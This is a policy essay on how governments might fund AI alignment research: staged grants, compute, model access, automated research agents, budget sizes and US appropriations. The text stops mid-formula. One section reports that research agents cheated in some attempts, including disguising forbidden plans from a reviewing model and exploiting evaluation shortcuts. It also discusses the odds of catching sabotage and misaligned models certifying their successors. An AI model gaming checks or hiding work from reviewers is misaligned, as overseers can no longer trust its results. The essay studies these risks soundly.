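A funder can wait to decide the final division of its money. It can start with more teams than it can afford to support in full, then give the rest of the money to those that do well.

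Suppose eight teams each want $25 million. Each has a one-in-four chance of being on a promising track. A promising team that gets the full $25 million has a 50% chance of a major result, and the others have no chance. If a funder with $100 million picks four teams at random and pays them in full, each has a 12.5% chance of a major result, and the chance of at least one success is 41%. The funder could instead give all eight teams $5 million each, which costs $40 million, and then split the remaining $60 million equally among three of them.

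| Strategy | Chance of at least one major result |
|---|---|
| Fund four teams in full from the start | 41% |
| Start eight and continue three, if early results show which are promising | 65% |
| Start eight and continue three, if early results show nothing | 33% |

Starting with eight teams helps a lot if the early results are informative, but otherwise it wastes money on five teams that never get enough to finish. A funder can therefore move money quickly in measurable work but should move it much more slowly in conceptual work.

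The same approach works for small grants. A funder could make one-person grants to 50 scientists and later give the best five enough money to hire a team. The people who decide shouldn't be the ones who chose the original projects, because few people like to admit that they backed the wrong team. They should also be able to end a large program and move its money to smaller ones. Otherwise successful small grants would grow into large programs that never shrink, and after ten years most of the budget would go to a few organizations.

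Funders also have to treat researchers reasonably well when they close a program. Researchers won't leave secure jobs for a program that might close with a month's notice, and a team that expects to lose its funding after one bad result will pick easy problems or hide its failures. Paying 28 people for six months after a program closes, at $300,000 a year each, would cost about $4 million, or a sixth of a $25 million program. It would cost less if the researchers found new jobs sooner. The funder could also give researchers credit, when they apply again, for clearly showing that an approach fails.

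If money always goes to the projects with the best results, however, it will drift away from problems without good feedback, as Wentworth feared. A government can prevent this by fixing in advance how much each class of problem gets and moving money only within the class. An audit team would then compete with other audit teams, and a theorist who has worked on one question for three years wouldn't lose her grant to someone who had a good year reducing cheating on coding tasks.

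## Compute, shared infrastructure and automated research

A government that can't find enough good researchers could give the existing ones more resources. Buying more graphics processors (GPUs), chips used to train and run AI models, doesn't require more mentors or push up researchers' salaries.

But somebody still has to decide what the chips should do. Suppose that useful research Q depends on researchers' time L and compute C, with exponents invented for the example:

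Q = L^0.7 × C^0.3.

Giving the same researchers ten times as much compute multiplies Q by only 10^0.3, or about 2, but a smaller increase can be a very good use of money for a group that has little compute. If a group spends 90% of its budget on people and 10% on compute, an extra dollar of compute adds 0.3/0.1 = 3 units of research for every 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.8 units that an extra dollar of salaries would add. The advantage shrinks as the group buys more compute, and disappears when compute reaches 30% of the budget. So buying compute gets around the shortage of people only for groups that have too little compute.

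### Whether researchers are short of compute

Most AI researchers don't list compute as their main problem. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed more than 500 of them and found that they worried more about talent and data. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. Those who already used a lot of compute were the exception, and wanted more.

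The researchers who ran the survey told AIhub that academics with little compute had already chosen subjects and projects that don't need much. A professor who gave up training models years ago won't complain about a shortage of chips, but she might do different work if she had them. The survey also covers AI research in general, and it predates most of the experiments in which alignment researchers run AI agents for days at a time.

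Alignment researchers seem to want more compute. MATS is raising its computing allowance to up to $16,000 a month per fellow, enough to run seven GPUs continuously at an assumed price of $3 per GPU hour. Outside groups that test new models for dangerous abilities told Axios that good security tests now use so much compute that they are becoming too expensive to build (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

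University groups are probably the best place to start. The 2025 headcount includes roughly 130 technical people at universities. Giving each of them $50,000 of compute a year, enough to run about two GPUs constantly, would cost $6.5 million a year. A fund that people can apply to would waste less than equal shares, because theorists would leave their GPUs idle.

### Access to the strongest models

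Some research needs a particular model, and the company that owns it may not sell the necessary kind of access. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, interviewed AI researchers and found that a lack of access to relevant models often limited their work. The access they needed varied a lot by subject. Someone using a model to write code can manage with an ordinary account, while someone studying how a model hides its aims may need to retrain it or look at its internal computations.

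*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that company employees will increasingly have better models than outsiders do. It lists five causes, starting with the one its author considers most serious:

- companies don't release their strongest models at all
- they release them months after their own staff start using them
- they add safeguards that block legitimate research
- prices and usage limits rise
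- they don't let outsiders retrain the models

The author thinks philanthropists could cover even much higher prices if companies would sell the access. Money would then solve only the fourth problem.

He guessed that safeguards wouldn't matter much, but people who replied to the essay disagreed. One said that safeguards against cyberattacks had become a huge problem for their control research. Another said that Apollo Research couldn't use Fable, an Anthropic model, without filters that block some work on AI development. OpenAI, by contrast, had given METR an unfiltered version of GPT-5.6 Sol to test before the model's release.

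Testers told Axios about similar problems. Several groups often share one connection with a usage cap, and some get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said this happens because the arrangement is voluntary, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies.

A government is in a stronger position than a nonprofit to negotiate access to AI models, since it regulates the companies that make them and buys from them. UK AISI says it has priority access to top models. It could ask for similar access for its grantees on approved projects, which would mostly take the time of a few negotiators and security staff. The EU's code of practice for AI developers says evaluators should have suitable access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. But that provision covers safety evaluations, so a university group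 using a model to speed up its own research would need a separate agreement.

### Shared tests and software

One team can build a test suite that everyone else can copy for free. Suppose 50 groups would each spend three months building their own tests for deception, or 12.5 years of work in total. If a shared suite takes three years of work, it frees 9.5 years for other research. Few other purchases directly ease the shortage of researchers. At $300,000 per researcher per year, the suite would cost $900,000.

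Some tests have large costs beyond salaries. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against foreign governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

Test suites also become less useful over time, because models improve until they all score near the top and developers may train on a published test, deliberately or by accident. A funder should therefore pay for several years of upkeep and keep some of the questions secret. Engineers can do most of that work, but choosing what to test takes an experienced researcher.

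### Public computing programs

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing time, data and AI tools from public agencies and companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. It started as a pilot in January 2024 and is becoming permanent, according to GovExec (2026). Bruch (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations center for it. That comes to $7 million a year for coordination, training and support.

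The UK government plans a larger investment of up to £2 billion in public computing, including over £1 billion to expand its AI Research Resource (AIRR) twentyfold by 2030. AIRR's machines include Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol.

Neither country appears to publish the share that goes to alignment. Alignment researchers can compete for time under general AI research, but the British calls have mostly favored other subjects. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* invited projects in fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defense and national security. Its *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (November 2025) was for AI in science. The launch opportunity also accepted only university and public-sector research groups, which ruled out the nonprofits where much of the field works.

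One percent of the £1 billion expansion would give alignment research about £10 million worth of computing over several years. That would be a useful addition to the £27 million Alignment Project, and a government could provide it without a new budget line by reserving computing time and appointing reviewers who understand alignment.

Free computing time still takes skill to use. According to Startup Mag, UKRI, the British research funding agency, wants companies new to one of its access routes to show in the first month that they can use the machines at scale, for example by using 10,000 GPU hours. A professor with two students might struggle to do that, so the program would work better with a few engineers who help alignment groups run their experiments. Public supercomputers also can't run AI companies' closed models, so researchers who need those models would still require credits and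 permission from the owners.

### Automated research on measurable failures

Computing time helps existing researchers, but AI systems might replace some of them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behavior out of language models, using ten failures that already had public tests. The paper has also circulated under the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

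| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
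| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Another copy of the model checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see each other's scores and code.

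The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. One low share reduces the geometric mean more than the ordinary average. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

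For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always beat the untrained model when an auditing program tried to provoke the bad behavior in conversation.

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

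Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted only about four ideas per failure and couldn't improve them after seeing a score, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per failure. Picking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. Researchers at the leading companies might also have had better ideas. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

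Even allowing for these objections, the price difference is large. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours, though neither figure includes GPUs. A funder that can test 150 agent-generated ideas cheaply doesn't need each one to be as good as a human's.

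An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, as people may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. They scored methods from 0, if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it did as well as it would have when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour including the training runs.

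But the winning method scored only 0.47 on coding problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports that the method produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's training system. Agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they start with.

Chen and colleagues had more success with a large model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced training data that raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The score covered only the ten failures, and Sonnet 5 had optimized for that same audit, so the two versions may differ more in other ways. Two of the three authors list an affiliation with Anthropic, which sells these models. The team has published its code, so outsiders can repeat the experiments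 on open models.

These experiments also bear on a dispute described in *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, over whether safety researchers need the newest models and a lot of compute, or whether open models, theory and time are enough. Chen's agents made their discoveries on small open models, which anyone can download. But the agents ran on one of the strongest models available, so a public program that relied on them would still depend on an AI company.

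### Open-ended questions

The same model did much worse on questions without a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about how language models take on personas, and the other about detecting when a model meets data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model fees and access to GPUs. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

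The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. When those ideas ran into difficulties, though, the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments and wrote up negative results that their evidence couldn't support.

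One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger grant probably wouldn't have helped. Their AI reviewers kept recommending rejection and raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

This evidence comes from two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. Models have improved since, but the result shows that success on measurable tasks doesn't guarantee success on open-ended ones, even for the same model in the same year.

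The contrast arises because agents are unreliable, and with a good automatic score a funder can pick out their best runs. On one task in *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent averaged about 31 points over its runs, but its best of three scored about 80. A funder with a trustworthy test can run the agent three times and keep the 80-point result, while a funder without one doesn't know which run to keep and can expect only the average score.

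### What people would still have to do

At $22 an hour, $10 million buys about 450,000 agent-hours, the equivalent of 280 people working 1,600 hours a year. The same money employs 33 researchers. Somebody still has to choose the questions and check the answers, so automation seems to solve only part of the hiring problem.

A project might take a researcher 400 hours: 50 to choose the question and design the measurements, 300 to do the experiments and 50 to check the results. She can finish four such projects a year. If agents do the experiments, each project takes 100 hours of her time, so she can finish 16. But if checking work she didn't do herself takes 150 hours instead of 50, she can finish only eight. If checking takes 350 hours, she can finish only four, however many agents the funder pays for.

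Checking automated research can cost more than producing it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that three AI agents wrote 117 papers for about $1,000, or $9 each. If an expert paid $150 an hour spent one day on each paper, checking them all would cost about $140,000 and take over half a year. AI reviewers may be too lenient to replace the expert. One scored the best agent's papers about as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference, but in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the most lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts of papers that experts later rejected.

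Wen and colleagues think that designing evaluations agents can't exploit is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main difficulty in alignment research. In their experiment, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. They caught this because they looked at the agent's methods as well as its scores.

Automation eases the shortage of junior staff more than the shortage of mentors, because senior researchers still have to choose questions and judge results. It could even worsen the shortage of mentors if groups replace junior researchers with agents, since fewer people would get the years of practice needed to become senior. A funder could require groups with large agent budgets to keep training people, and could have those trainees check the agents' work.

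Some important failures are also hard to measure. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to work on when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. An agent that can try a method every half hour makes quick progress on sycophancy, but it would get far fewer attempts at a problem where each test takes a week.

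### Researchers that may themselves be misaligned

Chen and colleagues found that the agents in these experiments cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly they resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and the reviewer was a copy of the model behind the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots.

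Human spot checks are better at catching common cheating than rare sabotage. If people examine 80 of the 1,601 methods at random and 1% of the methods contain sabotage, they have about a 55% chance of finding at least one case. If an agent has sabotaged only one important method, the chance is 5%. Researchers can improve these odds by checking every method they plan to use, and by having models from different developers review each other's work. Both cost money, but the first also takes expert time.

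Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could mislead people even if no agent deliberately sabotages it. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals the purpose of a test to the model being tested. If copies of one model do much of the work, the results are more likely to share weaknesses.

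These errors could build up if each generation of AI helps certify the next. Suppose people and agents together judge each new model's safety correctly 95% of the time, and the judgments are independent. The chance that five in a row are correct is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The real chance could be lower, because a misaligned model that passes would help judge its successor.

I think these risks are a reason to keep agents on tasks where people can check the outcome, rather than to avoid using agents altogether. A public program could begin with failures for which good tests exist, keep the final tests where agents can't reach them, and measure how often its reviewers catch errors it has planted.

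### Speeding up general AI development

Much of this infrastructure is also useful for making AI more capable. The system that Chen and colleagues built searches for training methods that raise a safety score. If it were given a coding score instead, it would search for methods that make a model better at coding. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents have already improved the training of small models in this way.

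Speeding up AI is also an official purpose of the public computing programs. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* calls specialized public compute crucial for faster AI innovation and economic growth. If alignment gets 1% of an expansion, a government shouldn't count the whole expansion as spending on safety.

The direct effect on the overall pace of AI is probably small. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion, so £1 billion spread over several years adds very little. A published method could have a larger effect, because companies can copy it for free and use it with far more compute than its inventors had. A funder can limit the harm by favoring resources that are much more useful for safety, such as collections of models with hidden faults or tests for sabotage, over general software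 for automating research. It could also share the riskiest tools only with approved groups.

### Spending now or waiting for better tools

If AI agents keep improving, a dollar of automated research will buy more next year than it does today. Let g be the factor by which this research per dollar grows in a year, and h the chance that results arriving a year later come too late to matter. Waiting a year is better if

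g × (1 − h) > 1.

If research per dollar doubles, waiting is better unless the chance of being too late exceeds 50%. If it grows tenfold, waiting is better unless that chance exceeds 90%. These thresholds are high, so the formula generally supports delaying work that agents will soon do much better.

Forecasts make the case look even stronger. *Model access for third-parties* quotes figures from the AI Futures forecasting model, in which AI speeds up software research 2.8 times in June 2028 and 84 times in February 2029. If prices stayed the same, money held back for those eight months would buy 30 times as much work. These figures are guesses about systems that don't exist, and the essay predicts smaller gains for other kinds of research.

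Waiting is dangerous under the same forecast, because outsiders whose models were three months behind would get a ninefold speedup in February 2029 instead of an 84-fold one. If companies stopped releasing their best models, a government that had saved a large reserve to use them might be unable to buy access. Epoch AI also expects that the top companies may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which could leave less for everyone else.

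Early research can also make later research more productive. Resolution, which is already paying for automation, argues that frontier models have only recently become good enough to make real progress on alignment theory, and that superintelligence might arrive within a few years. A group that starts now will learn which tasks agents do badly and how to catch their errors. Building good tests also takes time, and more money later can't make up for all the time lost by starting late.

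For work that depends on people, g is close to 1, because an hour of a researcher's work won't produce much more next year than it does now, so even a small chance that the work comes too late favors spending now. A government should therefore pay immediately for test suites, for staff who can check automated work, and for agreements on access to closed models. It can wait to buy large amounts of agent time, and it should be wary of buying too many chips early, since they lose value as better ones appear.

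Agencies often can't save money the way a foundation can, because they may lose what they don't spend. A ministry could instead sign a multi-year contract that lets it buy computing and model access when it needs them, with a small guaranteed minimum purchase. It could start with $5 million of agent time a year and raise the amount only while its reviewers can keep up. If unchecked results began to pile up, it would spend the next million dollars on reviewers instead of agents.

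## What budgets of different sizes could buy

Proposals for public spending on AI safety range from $20 million a year for one US center to more than 1% of GDP. Most include a goal or a total, but not who would do the work.

### Proposals for large budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They noted that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and argued that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early. They listed research areas and suggested prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product once somebody makes it. They named no sum, and the amount depends heavily on which budget a government counts.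 A third of the Genesis Mission's $5 billion would be about $1.7 billion, while a third of NIST's $55 million for AI research would be about $18 million. Alignment would get only part of either amount, because their research areas also include bias and defenses against misuse.

Other people have called for a new Manhattan Project. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) suggests "several billion dollars" and notes that the original project cost $24 billion in today's money. The new project would make the AI companies work together on safety, build secure government data centers, open large models to outside scientists and provide computing for government use. The proposal gives no budget for any of these. Much of the money would go to training models more powerful than companies can profitably build, so that researchers could see the dangers early.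 Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023), published the same month, proposes a "San Francisco Project" to work out how to build safe AI.

A government would need to state in law whether such a project may train frontier models. Fortune (2025) reported that former Google chief Eric Schmidt and two co-authors had warned that year against a Manhattan Project-style push to build artificial general intelligence. A safety project that trains the world's strongest models could be hard to distinguish from such a push.

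*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, has by far the most detailed budget. The proposed laboratory, named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together, would spend €31.5 billion over three years. Chips would cost €13 billion, the connections between them €5 billion, buildings and cooling €6.5 billion, energy €1.5 billion and other operations €1 billion. The remaining €4.5 billion, only 14% of the total, would pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year. The laboratory's main mission would be trustworthy AI, but it would also train large models and help European companies compete.

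The International Center for Future Generations, the think tank behind the plan, accepts in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that the infrastructure won't be enough without the right people, and that a public project could easily lose them to companies. Brundage says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the main obstacle to a CERN for AI is that nobody has a detailed plan that deals with doubts about feasibility and with what companies and countries want. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* objects to the whole idea, arguing that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research. If that is right, the next billion would be better spent on inspectors and treaty negotiators.

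Proposals before the US Congress are much smaller. The House bill for the government's AI center would authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center needed. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the center, which gets about an eighth as much as its UK counterpart, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times the center's. On these figures, the UK institute gets roughly $60 million to $80 million a year, so $100 million would give the US center more funding than the UK institute.

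After the November 2026 election, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suggested that the new Congress put "proper funding" for the center into bills that a president can hardly veto, such as those that keep the government open, but he didn't say how much. Most of the AI safety bills in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) would impose rules on companies, such as audits, incident reports and kill switches. These would give the center more work but wouldn't necessarily fund alignment research.

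### How many researchers the money would add

If a share s of a yearly budget B goes to people, and each researcher costs p a year, the budget pays for

N = s × B / p

researchers. With half the budget going to people at $500,000 each, $100 million pays for 100 researchers, $1 billion for 1,000 and $10 billion for 10,000. The field probably has about 750 technical people now, so these budgets would make it roughly 1.1, 2.3 and 14 times as large.

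Each researcher costs $1 million in total, of which $500,000 covers salary, taxes, benefits and office costs and the rest covers everything else. The $300,000 assumed earlier, which included computing, is more realistic for university and nonprofit researchers. A program that needed a thousand people would have to recruit many of them from AI companies.

Pay would also rise as the program grew. Suppose the present 750 people cost $300,000 each, or $225 million in total, and everyone's pay rises together. The labor-supply formula then gives the number of researchers that half of each budget would add.

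| Yearly budget | At a fixed $500,000 each | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100 | 110 | 50 |
| $1 billion | 1,000 | 890 | 360 |
| $10 billion | 10,000 | 5,400 | 1,400 |

A fixed price per researcher is a reasonable guess for a $1 billion budget if supply responds well to pay, but it is much too optimistic for $10 billion. At that size, the average researcher would cost about $860,000 even with a supply elasticity of 2, and $2.4 million with an elasticity of 0.5.

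The number of researchers a budget can employ depends about as much on the share spent on people as on their pay. The next table shows how many researchers $1 billion a year would employ. The 14% share comes from the plan for a CERN for AI.

| Share spent on people | $300,000 each | $500,000 each | $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2,330 | 1,400 | 700 |
| 50% | 1,670 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 14% | 470 | 280 | 140 |

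Recruiting scientists from other fields could raise these numbers. Suppose a government pays $400,000 a year for two students and half of a professor's time. Spending $200 million this way would bring in 500 professors and 1,000 students, equivalent to 1,250 full-time people. The same money would hire only 400 people at $500,000 each. The students would still be learning, but they would have supervisors. The hard part is finding 500 professors who are interested in alignment and good at it. The UK's Alignment Project received over 800 applications and funded 60 projects.

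### What each budget could pay for

A program of $100 million a year could consist mostly of things whose costs are already fairly clear.

| Use | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| A grant round the size of the UK's Alignment Project | $35 million |
| 15 teams of six or seven people for measurable experiments | $30 million |
| 25 professors with their students | $10 million |
| A public collection of models with hidden faults | $7.5 million |
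| Computing for university groups | $6.5 million |
| Research time for AI agents | $5 million |
| Reviewers and repeat experiments | $6 million |

This program would employ around 300 people, because most would earn university or nonprofit salaries. Within two years, it could probably spend most of its money well. The expert survey supports spending tens of millions of dollars a year on the tractable areas alone, and many of the professors and grantees would come from outside the field.

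With $1 billion a year, a government could also run several directed programs. Spending $300 million of it on computing, at $3 per GPU hour, would keep about 11,400 GPUs running all year. But 1,000 new researchers would need about 200 supervisors, if each supervised five people. Coefficient Giving already expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, so another billion of public money next year would mostly compete for the same staff. A budget of that size could be sensible in five years, if the field has grown.

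The United States could afford $10 billion a year. According to Lawfare, the Manhattan and Apollo programs each took about 0.4% of GDP a year, which would be $100 billion today. (The $24 billion above is the Manhattan Project's total cost adjusted only for inflation.) But $10 billion is about as much as the Senate Appropriations Committee proposes for the National Science Foundation and NIST together in fiscal 2027. The 10,000 researchers would need 2,000 supervisors, nearly three times the number of technical people in the field today.

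A $10 billion program would have to spend most of its money on machines. Some could go to automated research. At $22 an hour, $1 billion buys about 45 million hours of work by AI agents. If every 20 of those hours require one hour of human checking, the checking would occupy about 1,400 people. The rest of the $10 billion could buy chips, but that would turn the program into something like a CERN for AI, with alignment as one of several purposes.

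A government could also require companies to set aside some of their own computing for safety, which would cost the public budget very little. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that starts with 5% of its computing on safety research, 50% on making models more capable and 45% on serving customers. In his scenario, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of services to allow more safety research, especially early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These percentages depend on assumed risks, and Gan's model has no shortage of researchers. But his reason for starting early, that knowledge gained early reduces the danger for all the time that remains, applies more widely.

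### Growing from $100 million to $1 billion

The following schedule starts in fiscal 2028, the earliest year a new item in the next US budget could get money. It assumes the program pays for one researcher per $1 million and 10% of researchers leave each year.

| Fiscal year | Budget | Researchers | New hires that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $100 million | 100 | 100 |
| 2029 | $250 million | 250 | 160 |
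| 2030 | $450 million | 450 | 225 |
| 2031 | $700 million | 700 | 295 |
| 2032 | $1 billion | 1,000 | 370 |

Each increase should depend on evidence that the program can use it. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgment, but these would be reasonable:

- Before going to $250 million, the program has enough reviewers, and in the first round they turned down at least $100 million of proposals that they would have been glad to fund.
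- Before going to $450 million, 50 supervisors are at work and 40 more have accepted offers, mostly people who weren't supervising alignment research before. Pay for the same few jobs is rising by less than 10% a year.
- Before going to $700 million, outside experts who don't know the dates judge papers from the 2029 grants to be about as good as those from 2028. Other groups have repeated most of the important results.
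- Before going to $1 billion, AI developers or government testers are using several of the program's methods, and reviewers catch most of the errors that the program plants in automated research.

If a condition isn't met, the budget should stay the same for a year. The government shouldn't relax the condition just to spend the money. Rapid progress in automated research could justify raising the budget faster, but only if people can check the results.

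The schedule has the same weakness as the NIH's doubling. If growth stops after 2032, the number of new hires falls from 370 to 100 in one year. The program should avoid building training courses that depend on 370 openings a year. It could fill many of the later posts with established scientists on half-time grants, who can return to their old subjects when the grants end. It should also tell universities by 2030 whether it expects to grow beyond $1 billion.

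### Yearly budgets and deadlines

A US agency normally has to ask for money every year and can't be sure of getting it. For fiscal 2026, the administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by 57%. Congress instead gave it $8.8 billion, only slightly less than the year before, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. But an agency that might lose more than half its budget can't safely promise a professor five years of salary.

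Congress also often passes budgets late. It passed five of the spending bills for fiscal 2026 on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year and after a partial shutdown (Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package*). If this happened in a year when the alignment program was due to grow from $100 million to $250 million, the program could spend only at the old rate, about $8 million a month, for the first four months. It would then have eight months to spend the remaining $217 million, or about $27 million a month. Its managers would have to triple monthly spending at once or lose some of the money.

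Agencies could lose money they haven't committed, because appropriations expire. A draft bill for fiscal 2027 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) would give the government's trade promotion agency $590 million, of which $102 million would stay available until 30 September 2028. The agency would have to commit the rest within the fiscal year. Agencies generally meet such a deadline by signing grants or contracts, and can make the payments later. This works well enough for a fund with many good proposals, but a program that is still looking for supervisors may have to choose in September between a weak project and no project.

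An alignment program should ask for money that stays available for at least three years. Then a late budget or a failed search for a director would delay the spending without making it worse. Officials could also pay for grants in full from the first year's money. If the program put $100 million into four-year grants, recipients would have $25 million a year, and a budget cut in the second year wouldn't affect those grants. The drawback is that, even with $100 million in new money every year, the program would take four years to reach $100 million of research a year.

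Congress sometimes promises money for several years ahead. In 2025 it gave NASA an extra $10 billion over several years, including $1.025 billion a year for four years for one rocket (SpacePolicyOnline's *Great News for NASA in the House-Senate FY2026 Appropriations Report*). It used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws with a simple majority. Congress could fund alignment research the same way, but not soon. In late 2026 Senator Chris Coons said Congress was out of time for a reconciliation bill, and it still hadn't agreed on overall spending for fiscal 2027 (Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*).

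The must-pass bills that Wiblin has in mind are more practical, but not all of them can provide money. Legislators often attach other measures to the annual defense authorization, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that both parties' House leaders want to use it to limit chip exports. But that bill only authorizes spending, so it couldn't pay anyone at the AI center. The more than two dozen House members who have joined a new caucus on AI safety would do more for alignment funding by working on the spending bill than on the defense bill.

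The growth schedule also needs conditional installments, because the request for fiscal 2029 will be well under way before the first alignment grants have produced anything. Congress could provide the full $250 million for 2029 but let the program spend the last $150 million only after an outside panel confirms that the program has met the conditions. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution works in a similar way. If the panel says no, the money should carry over into the next year. If it expired instead, everyone involved would have a reason to want the panel to say yes.

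### Whether high stakes justify waste

Some people would consider this caution a mistake. They might say that if AI could kill everyone, a government should fund anything that could help and accept that most of what it funds will fail.

The economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate how much a country should be willing to pay. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds a model around this idea. If x is spending, the remaining risk is

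δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

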